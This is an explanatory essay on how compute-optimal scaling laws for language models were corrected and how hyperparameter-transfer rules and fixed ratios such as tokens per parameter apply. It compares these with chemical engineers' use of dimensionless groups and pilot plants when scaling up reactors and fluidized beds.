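Errors in small runs once misled much of the field about how large to make its models. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.88, or as C^0.73 after a correction for batch size. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5. Under the uncorrected 2020 result, a run with ten times the compute should use a model 7.6 times as large and only 1.3 times as much data. Under the 2022 result, both should grow about 3.2 times. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the 2020 formulas give a best model size of about 3.8 trillion parameters, or 820 billion with the correction. Chinchilla had 70 billion and outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

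In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, to find out why the two groups disagreed. They first imitated the 2020 set-up, which gave exponents of 0.86 and 0.84 on two datasets, and then corrected one thing at a time.

The 2020 compute count left out the model's last layer, which produces the scores for the next token. This understated compute by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. Counting the layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. Kaplan's group had also used the same warmup, about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Warmup is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero, and at small budgets it lasted at least as long as the best run. Using a warmup that grew with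 model size then lowered the exponent to 0.60. Finally, tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one optimizer setting for each model size lowered it to 0.52 on one dataset and 0.50 on the other.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected another cause: the 2020 runs didn't lower the learning rate on a schedule suited to their length. When Porian and colleagues corrected this, the exponent moved only from 0.60 to 0.57. Their final version reached an exponent of 0.50 without lowering the learning rate at all.

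All three faults mattered most for small models and would have faded as models grew. They made the best model at small budgets look smaller than it was, which made the fitted line too steep. This error was not visible in the quality of the fit. On one dataset, R² was 0.998 for both the imitation of the 2020 set-up and the fully corrected version.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song reached a related explanation by assuming that the Chinchilla formula was correct and using it to simulate 20 models in the 2020 paper's size range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. Like Kaplan's group, they left the embedding, the table that converts tokens into numbers, out of the parameter count. A straight line fitted to the simulated results had a slope close to the 2020 paper's 0.73. With parameters counted this way, the relation between compute and best model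 size bends at small sizes, so the 2020 slope could be right for small models and wrong for large ones.

### How much tuning small models need

Many later scaling laws have had similar problems. Margaret Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed the field in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025). According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, the survey found that researchers fit their laws in very different ways and often left the details out of their papers. Lourie and colleagues report that the survey also found that many laws were hard to reproduce, and that those based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

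Lourie and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested whether small models are too small to follow a scaling law. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to guide their decisions, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each size, they trained models with randomly drawn hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size, warmup and weight decay. They fitted the formula only to the lowest loss they found for each model size and amount of data.

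The result depended on the number of settings tried at each model size. With 4, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law appeared but its forecasts were weak, and with 256 the law was accurate. In the full search, which covered more than 800 settings at each of the four small sizes, the typical error on the 268-million-parameter models was about 0.0045 bits per character of text.

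Small models need so many tries because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four settings has a 72% chance of missing that band at the smaller size and a 27% chance at the larger one. With too few tries, the smallest models look worse than they should, and the line tilts as it did in 2020. These percentages depend on very wide search ranges, with learning rates that differed by a factor of up to 10,000. A team that starts from a well-tested recipe would presumably need fewer tries.

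Lourie and colleagues compared six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law with each, which seems to contradict Porian and colleagues. The likely explanation is that Lourie and colleagues were forecasting loss, whereas Porian and colleagues were looking for the best model size. Loss is nearly flat around the best split, so a different count can shift the recommended size a lot with little harm to the loss forecast.

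Even with careful tuning, the forecasts became unreliable when extended far enough. Lourie and colleagues made several independent fits, each using 128 runs per size at the four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because their estimates of the floor varied.

This can change which recipe looks better. In a case study, Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a stable range. "Pre-norm" models have them before each processing step and "post-norm" models after it. When each design had its own fitted floor, the extended curves showed post-norm overtaking pre-norm at sizes beyond any they had tested. When both designs shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They couldn't tell from the runs which assumption was right. They preferred pre-norm because it did better within the measured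 range and was easier to tune, and the field had reached the same conclusion years earlier. Since they knew that answer beforehand, the case study is only weak evidence that the method would settle an open question.

The study was also tiny by current standards. The test models used about 64 times the compute of the largest models in the fit, but that was only about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per run. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model used roughly 180,000 times as much. The experiments are good evidence that very small models follow a scaling law when thoroughly tuned, but they don't show whether a law fitted at 34 million parameters would hold for a model thousands of times larger.

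### Planning the trials

Lourie and colleagues use the regression weights and the rate at which random search improves to work out how to divide compute among the trial sizes. If k settings matter at a given size, the expected gap to the best possible loss after M tries shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/k). A hundred tries with two important settings do about as well as 14 tries with one, or nearly 900 with three. In their experiments, fewer settings mattered as models grew.

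Lourie and colleagues work through an example with four model sizes, each using four times as much compute per run as the one before, and a target one step beyond the largest. The smallest size gets the most runs but uses little of the total compute. The largest has the most weight in the forecast, so it gets about three times as much compute as the next one down, though about a fifth fewer runs. The second-smallest has a weight of zero and gets almost no runs. They haven't yet tried this plan in practice, and leaving out most runs at the second-smallest size looks risky. It depends on the line being straight, which requires a known floor. When the floor is unknown, the middle sizes help show how much the curve bends.

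*A Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends using at least five models, which can be small. Models closer in size to the target usually gave better forecasts, but one unusual run could distort the fit. Adding the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, for example, sometimes made the forecast worse, and the team found no way to identify such a run from the smaller models alone. Lourie and colleagues prefer a few widely spaced sizes to many close together. The two recommendations probably suit different situations. The MIT and IBM team used other people's models, often with one run per size, so it needed more models to average out the noise, whereas Lourie and colleagues reduced the noise by running hundreds of trials at each size.

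Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint gives the loss after fewer tokens than the full run, so the same runs provide more data. The MIT and IBM team found that fits using checkpoints were much more accurate than fits using only the ends of runs, provided the fits excluded the earliest part of training. For some model families, including OPT and Pythia, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens reduced errors from above 15% to between 4% and 10%.

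Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss, so a checkpoint saved before then isn't equivalent to a finished run. Lourie and colleagues got around this by keeping the rate constant after warmup, saving eight checkpoints, and training a separate copy of each a little further while lowering the rate. This gave them eight finished models for less than half the compute of eight separate runs. In their tests, lowering the rate reduced the squared error of the forecast by 98%. However, all eight models have the same size and settings, so bad settings would make all eight results bad. The developer can also learn a lot from them about the effect of more data, but nothing directly about the effect of a larger model.

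A developer should also keep at least one mid-sized run out of the fit, larger than the other trials but much cheaper than the target. In the refits of the Chinchilla data, three sets of constants agreed at a billion parameters but predicted losses of 1.92, 1.97 and 2.01 at 70 billion. Those gaps of 2 to 3% are several times the error of the better forecasts, so one well-tuned run at that size could rule out at least one of the three before anyone paid for a model with 20,000 times the compute. The test works only if the developer fixes the formula first, which is why Lourie and colleagues kept their 268-million-parameter models separate from the validation sizes.

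A developer with a large budget can also train the target model itself for about 30% of its planned run and extend its loss curve from there, as the MIT and IBM team suggests. This removes the need to extrapolate across model sizes, but the developer must pay for nearly a third of the run before getting the forecast.

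## What chemical engineers hold constant when they enlarge a process

A small chemical plant usually has to differ from the large one, so engineers must decide which differences are acceptable. They mainly do this by describing the process with ratios that have no units and keeping the most important ones the same at both sizes. Occasionally they can instead test one part of the plant at full size, much as a developer can start training the target model and forecast from its early results.

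### From quantities to ratios

*Modeling in Chemical Engineering* (van Brakel, 2000) illustrates the idea with roast turkeys. The time t that heat takes to reach the middle of the bird depends on the bird's diameter d and on the meat's density ρ, heat capacity C and thermal conductivity λ. These five quantities combine into one ratio whose units cancel, the Fourier number λt/(ρCd²). Two birds of the same shape, with the same starting and surface temperatures, are equally done when their Fourier numbers are equal. Because the meat is the same in both, the cook can tell without solving any heat-flow equations that the time must grow with the square of the diameter. A turkey twice as wide weighs eight times as much but needs only four times as long.

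Engineers call such a ratio a dimensionless group, and they find these groups by dimensional analysis. They list every quantity that affects the result, then count the basic dimensions in which those quantities are measured, such as mass, length and time. According to a theorem named after Edgar Buckingham, the number of independent groups is the number of quantities minus the number of dimensions.

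For the power needed to turn a stirrer in a tank of liquid, the list is the power P, the stirrer's speed n in turns per second, its diameter D, and the liquid's density ρ and viscosity μ. That makes five quantities in three dimensions, so

5 − 3 = 2 groups: P/(ρn³D⁵) and ρnD²/μ

The first is the power number and the second is the Reynolds number. With these, an engineer only has to measure one curve, the power number against the Reynolds number, rather than how the power changes with each of the other four quantities. The curve applies to tanks of any size with the same shape.

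The Reynolds number is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a moving fluid. When it is low, viscosity damps out disturbances and the flow is smooth, or laminar. As it rises, the flow breaks up into eddies and becomes turbulent. In stirred tanks, Cleaver puts laminar flow below a Reynolds number of about 10 and full turbulence above about 10,000. In the turbulent range the power number is constant, so the stirring power is proportional to ρn³D⁵, where ρ is the fluid's density, n is the impeller's rotational speed and D is its diameter.

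Engineers distinguish several kinds of similarity between a small system and a large one. Geometric similarity means every length in one is the same multiple of the corresponding length in the other. Kinematic similarity means the velocities at corresponding points are also in a fixed ratio and point the same way, so the flow has the same pattern. Dynamic similarity means the same is true of the forces at those points. If inertia and viscosity are the only forces that matter, geometrically similar equipment with equal Reynolds numbers has all three.

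Van Brakel compares a smooth pipe 1 centimetre wide and 1 metre long with one 1 metre wide and 100 metres long. With the same liquid in both, the Reynolds numbers match if the liquid in the large pipe moves a hundredth as fast. The liquid then takes 10,000 times as long to pass through the large pipe. The extra time is harmless if the liquid is only flowing, but not if it is also reacting.

### A tank with 125 times the volume

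Cleaver's main example is a stirred tank made five times larger in every dimension, which gives it 125 times the volume. The liquid stays the same and the flow is turbulent. Because the tank's shape is also fixed, the engineer can choose only the stirrer's speed.

That choice determines the power per litre, which is proportional to n³D², and the speed of the blade tips, which is proportional to nD. It also determines the mixing time, which is proportional to 1/n because, as a rule of thumb, a tank is 99% mixed once its whole volume has passed through the stirrer five times, and this takes about 39 turns in a typical tank of any size. The table shows four options, with every figure given as a multiple of its value in the small tank.

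| Held constant | Stirrer speed | Mixing time | Power per litre | Tip speed | Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power per litre | 0.34 | 2.9 | 1 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Mixing time | 1 | 1 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Tip speed | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Reynolds number | 0.04 | 25 | 0.0016 | 0.2 | 1 |

Engineers most often keep power per litre constant. This preserves the fine-scale turbulence, but mixing becomes almost three times slower in a tank with 125 times the volume. If fast blades would damage the material, they keep the tip speed constant instead, which reduces the power per litre to a fifth at the same enlargement. Constant mixing time would suit a fast reaction, but it takes 25 times the power per litre, or 3,125 times the total power, which Cleaver regards as prohibitive. With a constant Reynolds number, the liquid would hardly move, because the large tank's stirrer would draw only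 a fifth of the total power that the small one does.

No single stirrer speed satisfies two rows at once. The engineer could also change the stirrer's size relative to the tank, but then the two tanks would not be geometrically similar, and the small tank's curve might no longer apply.

Heat adds another conflict, because the 125-fold tank has only a fifth as much wall per litre. If the reaction releases the same heat per litre and each square metre of wall conducts equally well, the temperature difference between the liquid and the coolant has to be five times larger. Suppose the small tank stays at 60 °C with cooling water at 50 °C. To stay at 60 °C, the 125-fold tank would need coolant at 10 °C, and a 1,000-fold tank, with a tenth as much wall per litre, would need it at −40 °C. Faster stirring helps heat reach the wall, but the stirrer's power also heats the liquid. Engineers therefore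 often abandon geometric similarity and add cooling surface.

In *Reactor Scale-up from Lab to Commercial*, Lattner, an engineer at ExxonMobil, imagines enlarging the human body as if it were a chemical reactor. The heart does the mixing, the skin does the cooling, and the reaction of sugar with oxygen gives off about 115 watts. Lattner's target is an industrial reactor of 1,000 cubic metres, about 14,000 times the volume of a 70-litre body. At that size, each litre has roughly a twenty-fourth of the skin it had before. Cooling through the skin and pumping with a heart no longer work, so a practical design would bubble air up through the liquid and put heat exchangers inside it. A pilot plant that copied the body would therefore produce data on mixing and cooling methods that the commercial plant couldn't use.

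### Damköhler's result

In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Damköhler showed that full similarity is impossible when enlarging a chemical reactor, as Riekert (1983) recounts in *Maßstabsvergrößerung chemischer Reaktionsapparate*. *Scaling of catalytic cracking fluidized bed downer reactor based on CFD simulations* lists the groups in Damköhler's scaling law. Two describe the reactor's shape, one is the Reynolds number, one compares the time the reaction needs with the time the material spends in the reactor, and two concern the heat of reaction. Engineers now call the ratio of available time to reaction time the Damköhler number. (Another version uses the mixing time in place of the available time.)

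The Damköhler and Reynolds numbers illustrate the conflict between these groups. If an engineer makes a tubular reactor five times as long and five times as wide, but keeps the liquid and temperature the same, the reaction needs as much time as before. The liquid then has to flow five times as fast to keep the Damköhler number constant, but a fifth as fast to keep the Reynolds number constant. An engineer studying only the flow could avoid this conflict by using a different liquid in the small-scale model, but in a reactor, replacing the liquid changes the chemistry.

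Engineers usually use partial similarity, which means matching the dimensionless groups that matter most and letting the others change. It is hard to know which groups matter most, but according to Zlokarnik's textbook *Dimensional Analysis and Scale-up in Chemical Engineering*, partial similarity is often the only option.

Johnstone and Thring's *Pilot Plants, Models, and Scale-up Methods in Chemical Engineering* (1957) classifies processes by regime, meaning the kind of mechanism that controls the rate. If one mechanism controls the rate, the engineer needs to match only the dimensionless groups for that mechanism. For example, when the slow step is a reaction in a well-mixed tank, the large tank needs the same temperature, composition and reaction time as the small one, but the stirring can differ. If mixing is the slow step, the engineer has to preserve the mixing. The hardest case is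 a mixed regime, where two mechanisms affect the result and their groups require different conditions.

The regime can also change between the small tank and the large one. Suppose the small tank's stirrer turns five times a second, so that mixing takes about 8 seconds. Cleaver's rule of thumb is that mixing doesn't interfere with a reaction whose half-life, the time in which half the material reacts, is at least eight times the mixing time. That limit is about one minute here, so mixing doesn't affect a reaction with a half-life of two minutes. An engineer who speeds up the stirrer will see no change in the yield and may conclude that stirring doesn't matter. In the tank 125 times as large, with the same power per litre, mixing takes about 23 seconds and the limit rises to three minutes. The same reaction now depends on the stirring, so the small-tank result, though correct, no longer applies.

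One remedy, which Cleaver recommends considering, is "down-tuning" small equipment until it reproduces the conditions in the large equipment. Here the engineer could slow the stirrer to 1.7 turns a second, which gives the small tank the same mixing time as the large one, and see whether the yield falls. The power per litre would then be only a twenty-fifth of the large tank's, so the test could exaggerate any problem that depends on fine turbulence. But it needs only a few batches in a small tank, and it would show whether mixing can affect the yield.

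*Pilot Plant Controlling Regimes and Scale-up Similitude* (2013), a talk to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, argued that engineers seldom determine which regime controls a pilot plant and so may match the wrong dimensionless groups. This is a practitioner's opinion rather than a survey finding, but the tank example shows how easily the mistake could happen.

Dimensional analysis also assumes that the list of quantities is complete, and van Brakel points out that the method doesn't reveal an omission. If an engineer leaves out surface tension, or the tendency of particles to stick together, the analysis still produces a set of dimensionless groups. The engineer can match all of them and still have two systems that behave differently. Zlokarnik's *Scale-up in Chemical Engineering* (2006) has a chapter on compiling the list and another on typical mistakes in using dimensional analysis.

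Van Brakel gives an extreme example of a bad model from outside the chemical industry. When a radioactive waste site opened at Maxey Flats, Kentucky, in 1963, its managers predicted that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch beyond the boundary. Within ten years it was two miles away. In van Brakel's view, nobody had a suitable description of the ground to put into the flow equations, so solving them better wouldn't have helped.

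### Avoiding some of the extrapolation

Sometimes a company can enlarge a plant without enlarging the part that is hard to predict. In a multi-tube reactor, a bundle of narrow tubes filled with catalyst sits inside a vessel of heating or cooling fluid. Lattner says the smallest adequate pilot is one tube with the full commercial diameter and height, since the commercial reactor just has more of these tubes. Engineers can't learn from a single tube whether the gas and coolant will reach every tube equally, but the heat, flow and chemistry inside it are already at full scale.

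Engineers are willing to extrapolate much further for some processes than for others. Sie and Krishna (1998), in *Process Development and Scale Up*, reproduce maximum factors for reliable scale-up that were first published in 1985. The factor is more than 10,000 for a multi-tube reactor or a stirred tank containing a single liquid phase, and 1,000 to 50,000 for distillation. It is only 50 to 100 for a gas-solid fluidized bed, in which gas flows up through loose particles, and 20 to 50 for drying and crystallization. These are old rules of thumb, not sharp limits, but the range is so wide that a scale factor alone is a poor guide to the risk.

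Another option is to keep one dimension at full size. In a pilot packed bed, a vessel filled with stationary catalyst, the gas has to move at the same speed as in the commercial reactor and stay in contact with the catalyst for the same time. The height of the bed is speed multiplied by time, so gas that travels at 1 metre a second and needs 10 seconds of contact has to pass through 10 metres of catalyst, however narrow the vessel is. Lattner's pilot for such a reactor is therefore about as tall as the commercial one and saves money only by being narrower.

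Even so, a tall pilot can be too expensive. Lattner calls this stage the "Valley of Death" because many good technologies run out of funding there. One of Lattner's examples is a methanol-to-olefins process, which turns methanol into raw materials for plastics. The developers wanted the demonstration unit to regenerate its catalyst continuously, with gas and particles moving as they would in a commercial plant, which required a very large reactor. They also studied the effect of size separately, in large fluidized beds that used air instead of the process gas, with helium as a tracer.

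Engineers commonly separate the physics from the chemistry in this way. Sie and Krishna describe small, hot units that test the real feedstock and catalyst, and larger "cold models" that reproduce the flow with safer, more convenient materials. A mathematical model then combines the two sets of results. This avoids building one huge pilot plant to test everything together, but the forecast can be no more accurate than the model.

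Riekert explains that engineers who rely on a model to scale up a reactor have to use it twice, because they can observe only how a laboratory reactor behaves, not the speed of the reaction itself. They first use the model to infer the reaction's constants from the laboratory results, then to predict the full-size reactor from those constants. If they mistake slow heat transfer for slow chemistry, for instance, the fitted constants will absorb the error. The model can then reproduce the laboratory results and still fail at full size, much as poorly tuned small AI training runs produced a well-fitting but misleading rule for AI model size in 2020. Riekert concluded that computation could not resolve Damköhler's dilemma.

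### Fluidized beds

Fluidized beds combine most of these difficulties. Gas blown up through a bed of fine particles makes them move like a boiling liquid. The moving particles carry heat very well, and operators can add and remove solids continuously, so companies use these beds to make gasoline and many other products. But much of the gas rises in bubbles, whose size and speed depend on the size of the bed, and in fast reactions the output depends on how quickly gas gets from the bubbles to the particles. Cocco and Chew (2024) say in *Fluidized Bed Scale-Up for Sustainability Challenges. 1. Tomorrow’s Tools* that developing a bed to commercial size can take more than ten years.

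Glicksman derived the most widely used scaling rules for fluidized beds in 1984. Maurer, Rüdisüli and colleagues (2013), in *Scale-up of Bubbling Fluidized Bed Reactors with Vertical Internals*, list the dimensionless quantities that these rules hold constant: the Reynolds number, the Froude number (the ratio of inertia to gravity), the ratio of gas density to particle density, the proportions of the bed, and the shape and size distribution of the particles.

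Engineers can match these groups in a small model as long as nothing in it has to react. Suppose the model is a quarter the size of a furnace in which a bed of sand burns fuel at 850 °C. The Froude number is u²/(gD), where u is the gas speed, g is gravity and D is the bed's diameter, so the gas in the model should move half as fast. Matching the Reynolds number as well requires a gas with about an eighth of the kinematic viscosity, which is viscosity divided by density. Room-temperature air is close, with about a ninth of the kinematic viscosity of air at 850 °C. It is also almost four times as dense as the hot air, so the particles have to be almost four times as dense as sand. They also have to be a quarter as wide, to match the model's scale. A small bed of metal powder in room-temperature air can therefore imitate the flow in the large furnace.

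Nothing burns in that model. Leckner (2011) concluded in *Scale-up of fluidized-bed combustion* that practical tests can't scale the flow and the combustion at the same time. Catalytic reactors have a similar problem. Maurer and colleagues note that changing the size of the catalyst particles can alter how active they are, which products they make and how quickly they wear out. A pilot plant has to test the commercial catalyst, so it can't use the particle size that Glicksman's rules require.

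Knowlton, Karri and Issangya, who work at a research company specializing in fluidized beds, distinguish "scaling" from "scale-up". Scaling means matching the dimensionless groups in units of different sizes, which they find most useful for cold models that help improve an existing plant. Scale-up means going from a pilot to a commercial plant. They say that matching the groups is generally not possible in scale-up, so engineers rely on experience and design models instead. They also warn that much of the gas can bypass the particles in a deep bed of fine powder. Commercial beds are usually deeper than pilot beds, so a pilot may show no bypassing.

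A taller pilot also gives bubbles more room to grow. If they reach about two thirds of a narrow bed's width, they turn into slugs, which fill the tube and rise more slowly than free bubbles. The gas then stays in contact with the particles for longer, so the small reactor can perform better than the large one will. Knowlton, Karri and Smith (2007), in *Hydrodynamic Scale-Up of Circulating Fluidized Beds*, looked for the width at which the walls no longer matter in a riser, a tall pipe in which gas carries the particles upward. The pressure drop was lowest in a pipe 100 millimetres wide but differed little between pipes of 200 and 300 millimetres, so they recommend measuring in pipes at least 200 millimetres wide.

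That is fairly weak evidence for a pipe that may be a metre or more across. Other properties kept changing with size. The coefficient for sideways mixing of the gas was 0.03 square metres per second in a riser about a metre wide, roughly ten times the typical value from the other studies that Knowlton and his co-authors list. They advise engineers to measure the coefficient with the actual particles, and note that logarithmic plots can hide how much such a quantity varies.

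Maurer and colleagues tried to keep both the catalyst and the flow constant in beds that contain rows of vertical cooling tubes. They treated the size of the gaps between the tubes, rather than the size of the whole vessel, as what governs the bubbles. An engineer can then keep the gaps, the particles and the bed height the same and widen the vessel by adding tubes. In a glass column, the bubbles were about the same size with 28 tubes as with 37, but larger with 19. The walls might start to matter in a bed with too few tubes, or the pressure measurement might be at fault, since it can overestimate bubbles in a smaller space. They planned tests with optical probes to find out. The method requires a pilot as tall as the commercial bed.

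Companies still normally test a process at several sizes. Chew and Cocco (2024), in *Fluidized Bed Scale-Up for Sustainability Challenges. 2. New Pathway*, describe a bench unit 2.5 to 5 centimetres wide that costs about $0.5 million, a laboratory bed 15 to 20 centimetres wide that costs $1 million or more, and a pilot 30 to 45 centimetres wide that typically costs over $20 million. The laboratory bed is usually too short to give the gas its commercial contact time, so it is mainly used to test the chemistry and the catalyst. Some companies add a large cold model, for more than $500,000, but Chew and Cocco doubt that it is always worth the money because it rarely reproduces the flow under operating conditions.

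Chew and Cocco want companies to use computer simulation much earlier. In 2007 Knowlton and his co-authors called it extremely risky to rely on simulation alone. Chew and Cocco report that several industries have since obtained reasonable predictions, and that simulating a commercial fluidized bed now takes weeks. The simulations still simplify a great deal. A commercial bed contains around 10^14 particles and programs can follow about 10^7, so each simulated particle stands for some ten million real ones. Most models also leave out the forces that make particles stick together, according to *Scale Up of Fluidized Bed Reactors* (2018), and engineers often estimate the missing values from experience or adjust them until the simulation matches a small bed. Chew and Cocco acknowledge that this adjustment may limit the model's use at a larger size.

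## What can be held constant when a training run is enlarged

AI developers face a problem similar to the chemical engineer's. A larger model needs more data and usually a different batch size, and the run may fail if the developer simply copies the small model's settings. Researchers have worked out rules for changing the settings with model size so that training proceeds in much the same way, and have found a few ratios worth keeping fixed.

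### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A language model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token inside a layer. To compute one output, a typical layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Before training, the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and their sum grows only in proportion to √n. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up and grow in proportion to n. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, each step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the width. The same learning rate therefore changes a layer's output about 16 times as much at a width of 4,096 as at 256.

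Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, increased a small image classifier from a width of 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The rate that worked best for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest one or made its training break down.

A single learning rate low enough for the other layers would leave the embeddings almost untrained. The embedding table has a separate row for each token, so the effect of changing it doesn't build up with width. The paper's method, maximal update parametrization (μP), therefore has a separate rule for each kind of weight. These are the rules for Adam when the width grows by a factor of m.

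| Weights | Variance of the random starting values | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | divided by m | divided by m |
| Output layer | divided by m² | divided by m |

With these rules, and a related change to how the model computes attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones), a training step has about the same effect on each layer at any width. The best base learning rate therefore barely changes as width increases. A developer can tune a narrow model and use the same settings for a wide one, which is called hyperparameter transfer.

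### A small model sets up a large one

In their largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then transferred its settings to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well as a GPT-3 model twice its size across a range of benchmarks.

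The paper reports two flaws in the comparison. The rerun used a different form of attention by mistake. Training with the transferred settings also kept breaking down until the team switched to higher-precision arithmetic, which the rerun didn't use. Tuning the small model clearly produced good settings for the large one, but those settings may not account for the whole improvement.

A smaller experiment on translation gave a cleaner comparison. The compute needed to try five settings on a 40-million-parameter model was enough to try 64 on a version a quarter as wide. Transferring the best of these to the full model gave slightly better translations than tuning the full model directly. When the team copied the settings without μP, training broke down.

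Transfer had limits even in 2022. The small model had to be at least about 256 wide and trained for at least 5,000 steps, among other minimums. Settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer well, because their best values depend on how much data there is as well as on model size.

There is also no full explanation of why transfer is useful. In practice, the best settings stop changing at modest widths while the loss keeps improving. A narrow model that was close to the infinitely wide one in every respect would already have the same loss, and nobody would need the large model. Yang and colleagues left explaining this difference to future work. Lourie and colleagues suggest that many transfer methods work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their settings than small ones. If so, one successful large run is only weak evidence for the exact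 transfer rule it used.

### Depth, batch size and training length

μP covers width, but a larger model usually has more layers too, and trains on more data in larger batches. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, extended the rules to all of these. The work was done at Apple.

Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total, so more layers make the total larger. Dividing each layer's contribution by a power of the depth corrects for this. Theory allows any power from ½ to 1. An earlier group had found that settings transferred less well from small models to large ones at ½, but Apple's team couldn't reproduce that problem and found that transfer worked at both ½ and 1.

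For batch size, the team used a mathematical limit in which each training step is very small, so training looks like a smooth path with random noise added. To stay on the same path with a batch four times as large, the developer doubles the learning rate and the weight decay (a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step). For longer training, the team observed that the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. It then proposed, as a general rule, that a run four times as long with the same batch size should use half the learning rate and half the weight decay. An earlier study had found exponents between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size, so the square root, an exponent of 0.5, is plausible but not very precise.

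The team then tuned a model with 50 million parameters in unusual detail, with separate settings for 13 kinds of component. With the best single set of values shared across components, the model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. The detailed settings still helped when transferred to a model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 420 times the compute, but the advantage shrank to a factor of about 1.3. The team doesn't know whether the transfer was imperfect or detailed tuning matters less in large models.

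### Two ratios to keep fixed

The first ratio is tokens per parameter, D/N. A value of about 20 gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but developers often choose a higher one to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, estimated that a model trained at 234 tokens per parameter can be 62% smaller than one trained at 20 and reach the same loss, but needs 67% more training compute. If the ratio stays fixed, a model ten times as large needs ten times the data and a hundred times the training compute.

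The other ratio comes from the optimizer. AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, changes each weight w as follows:

w_new = (1 − ηλ) × w_old − η × update

Here η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Each step shrinks the weight slightly, which gradually erases the effect of old updates. The current weight is therefore a kind of running average over about the last 1/(ηλ) steps. Dividing by the total number of steps, T, gives this averaging time as a share of the run:

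τ = 1/(ηλT)

If η is 0.001 and λ is 0.1, the averaging time is 10,000 steps, which is a fifth of a 50,000-step run but a fiftieth of a 500,000-step run. To keep the share at a fifth in the longer run, the developer has to divide ηλ by ten. A shorter averaging time lets the model move away from its random starting point more quickly, but leaves it more exposed to noise from recent batches.

Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, trained models with 610 million parameters while varying the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size. Runs with the same τ had loss curves of very similar shape, whichever setting was changed. Members of the same group had found in earlier experiments that the best τ depends only on tokens per parameter, and falls as that ratio rises. A developer can therefore find the best τ on a small model and use it for a larger one with the same ratio.

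Apple's rules also keep τ fixed, but in a different way. When the width, batch size or training length changes, the factors for η, λ and T multiply to exactly 1.

### Loss curves that coincide

When developers keep these ratios fixed, they can often predict the shape of the whole loss curve as well as its end. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained models of about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the pixels of small pictures or the moves in chess games. They rescaled each loss curve:

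ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E)/(L(1) − E)

where x is the fraction of the run completed, L(x) the loss at that point and E the irreducible loss. The curves from different sizes then fell almost exactly on top of one another, which the paper calls scaling collapse. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the differences between sizes became smaller than the differences between runs of a single model with different random starting points.

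The Chinchilla formula helps explain this. At the best split of compute, the extra loss from limited data is always α/β times the extra loss from limited model size. If the formula also describes the loss partway through a run with a constant learning rate, the rescaled curve is

ℓ(x) = (r x^(−β) + 1)/(r + 1), where r = α/β

and the model's size has dropped out. With the 2022 exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the loss above the floor would be 50% higher than its final value after a tenth of the run and 12% higher at the halfway point, for a model of any size. Real runs lower the learning rate as they go, which bends the curve. Qiu and colleagues used a simplified model of the noise in training to argue that this bends the curves for all sizes in the same way.

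Collapse is sensitive to mistakes in scaling. In one experiment, the team gave networks of different widths the same learning rate instead of following μP. The rescaled curves separated even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical. On chess, the curves also separated when the data grew faster with model size than the best split requires, though the final losses were only slightly worse.

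Bergsma and colleagues showed that collapse also occurs in ordinary language models, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves matched closely at 80 tokens per parameter. At 234, the larger models' curves deviated late in training because their loss on the training text fell too far, while their loss on other text did not deviate. The curves for Meta's Llama 2 models don't collapse, because both tokens per parameter and τ vary across the family.

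### Forecasting the whole curve

In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues at Meta (2026) combined collapse with an ordinary scaling law. The scaling law predicts the final loss, and the common curve gives the path to it. They left the first few hundred steps out of the rescaling because training behaves differently at the start. Using models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout the run. The average error was 0.16%, compared with 1.06% using Qiu's rescaling and 0.71% using Bergsma's.

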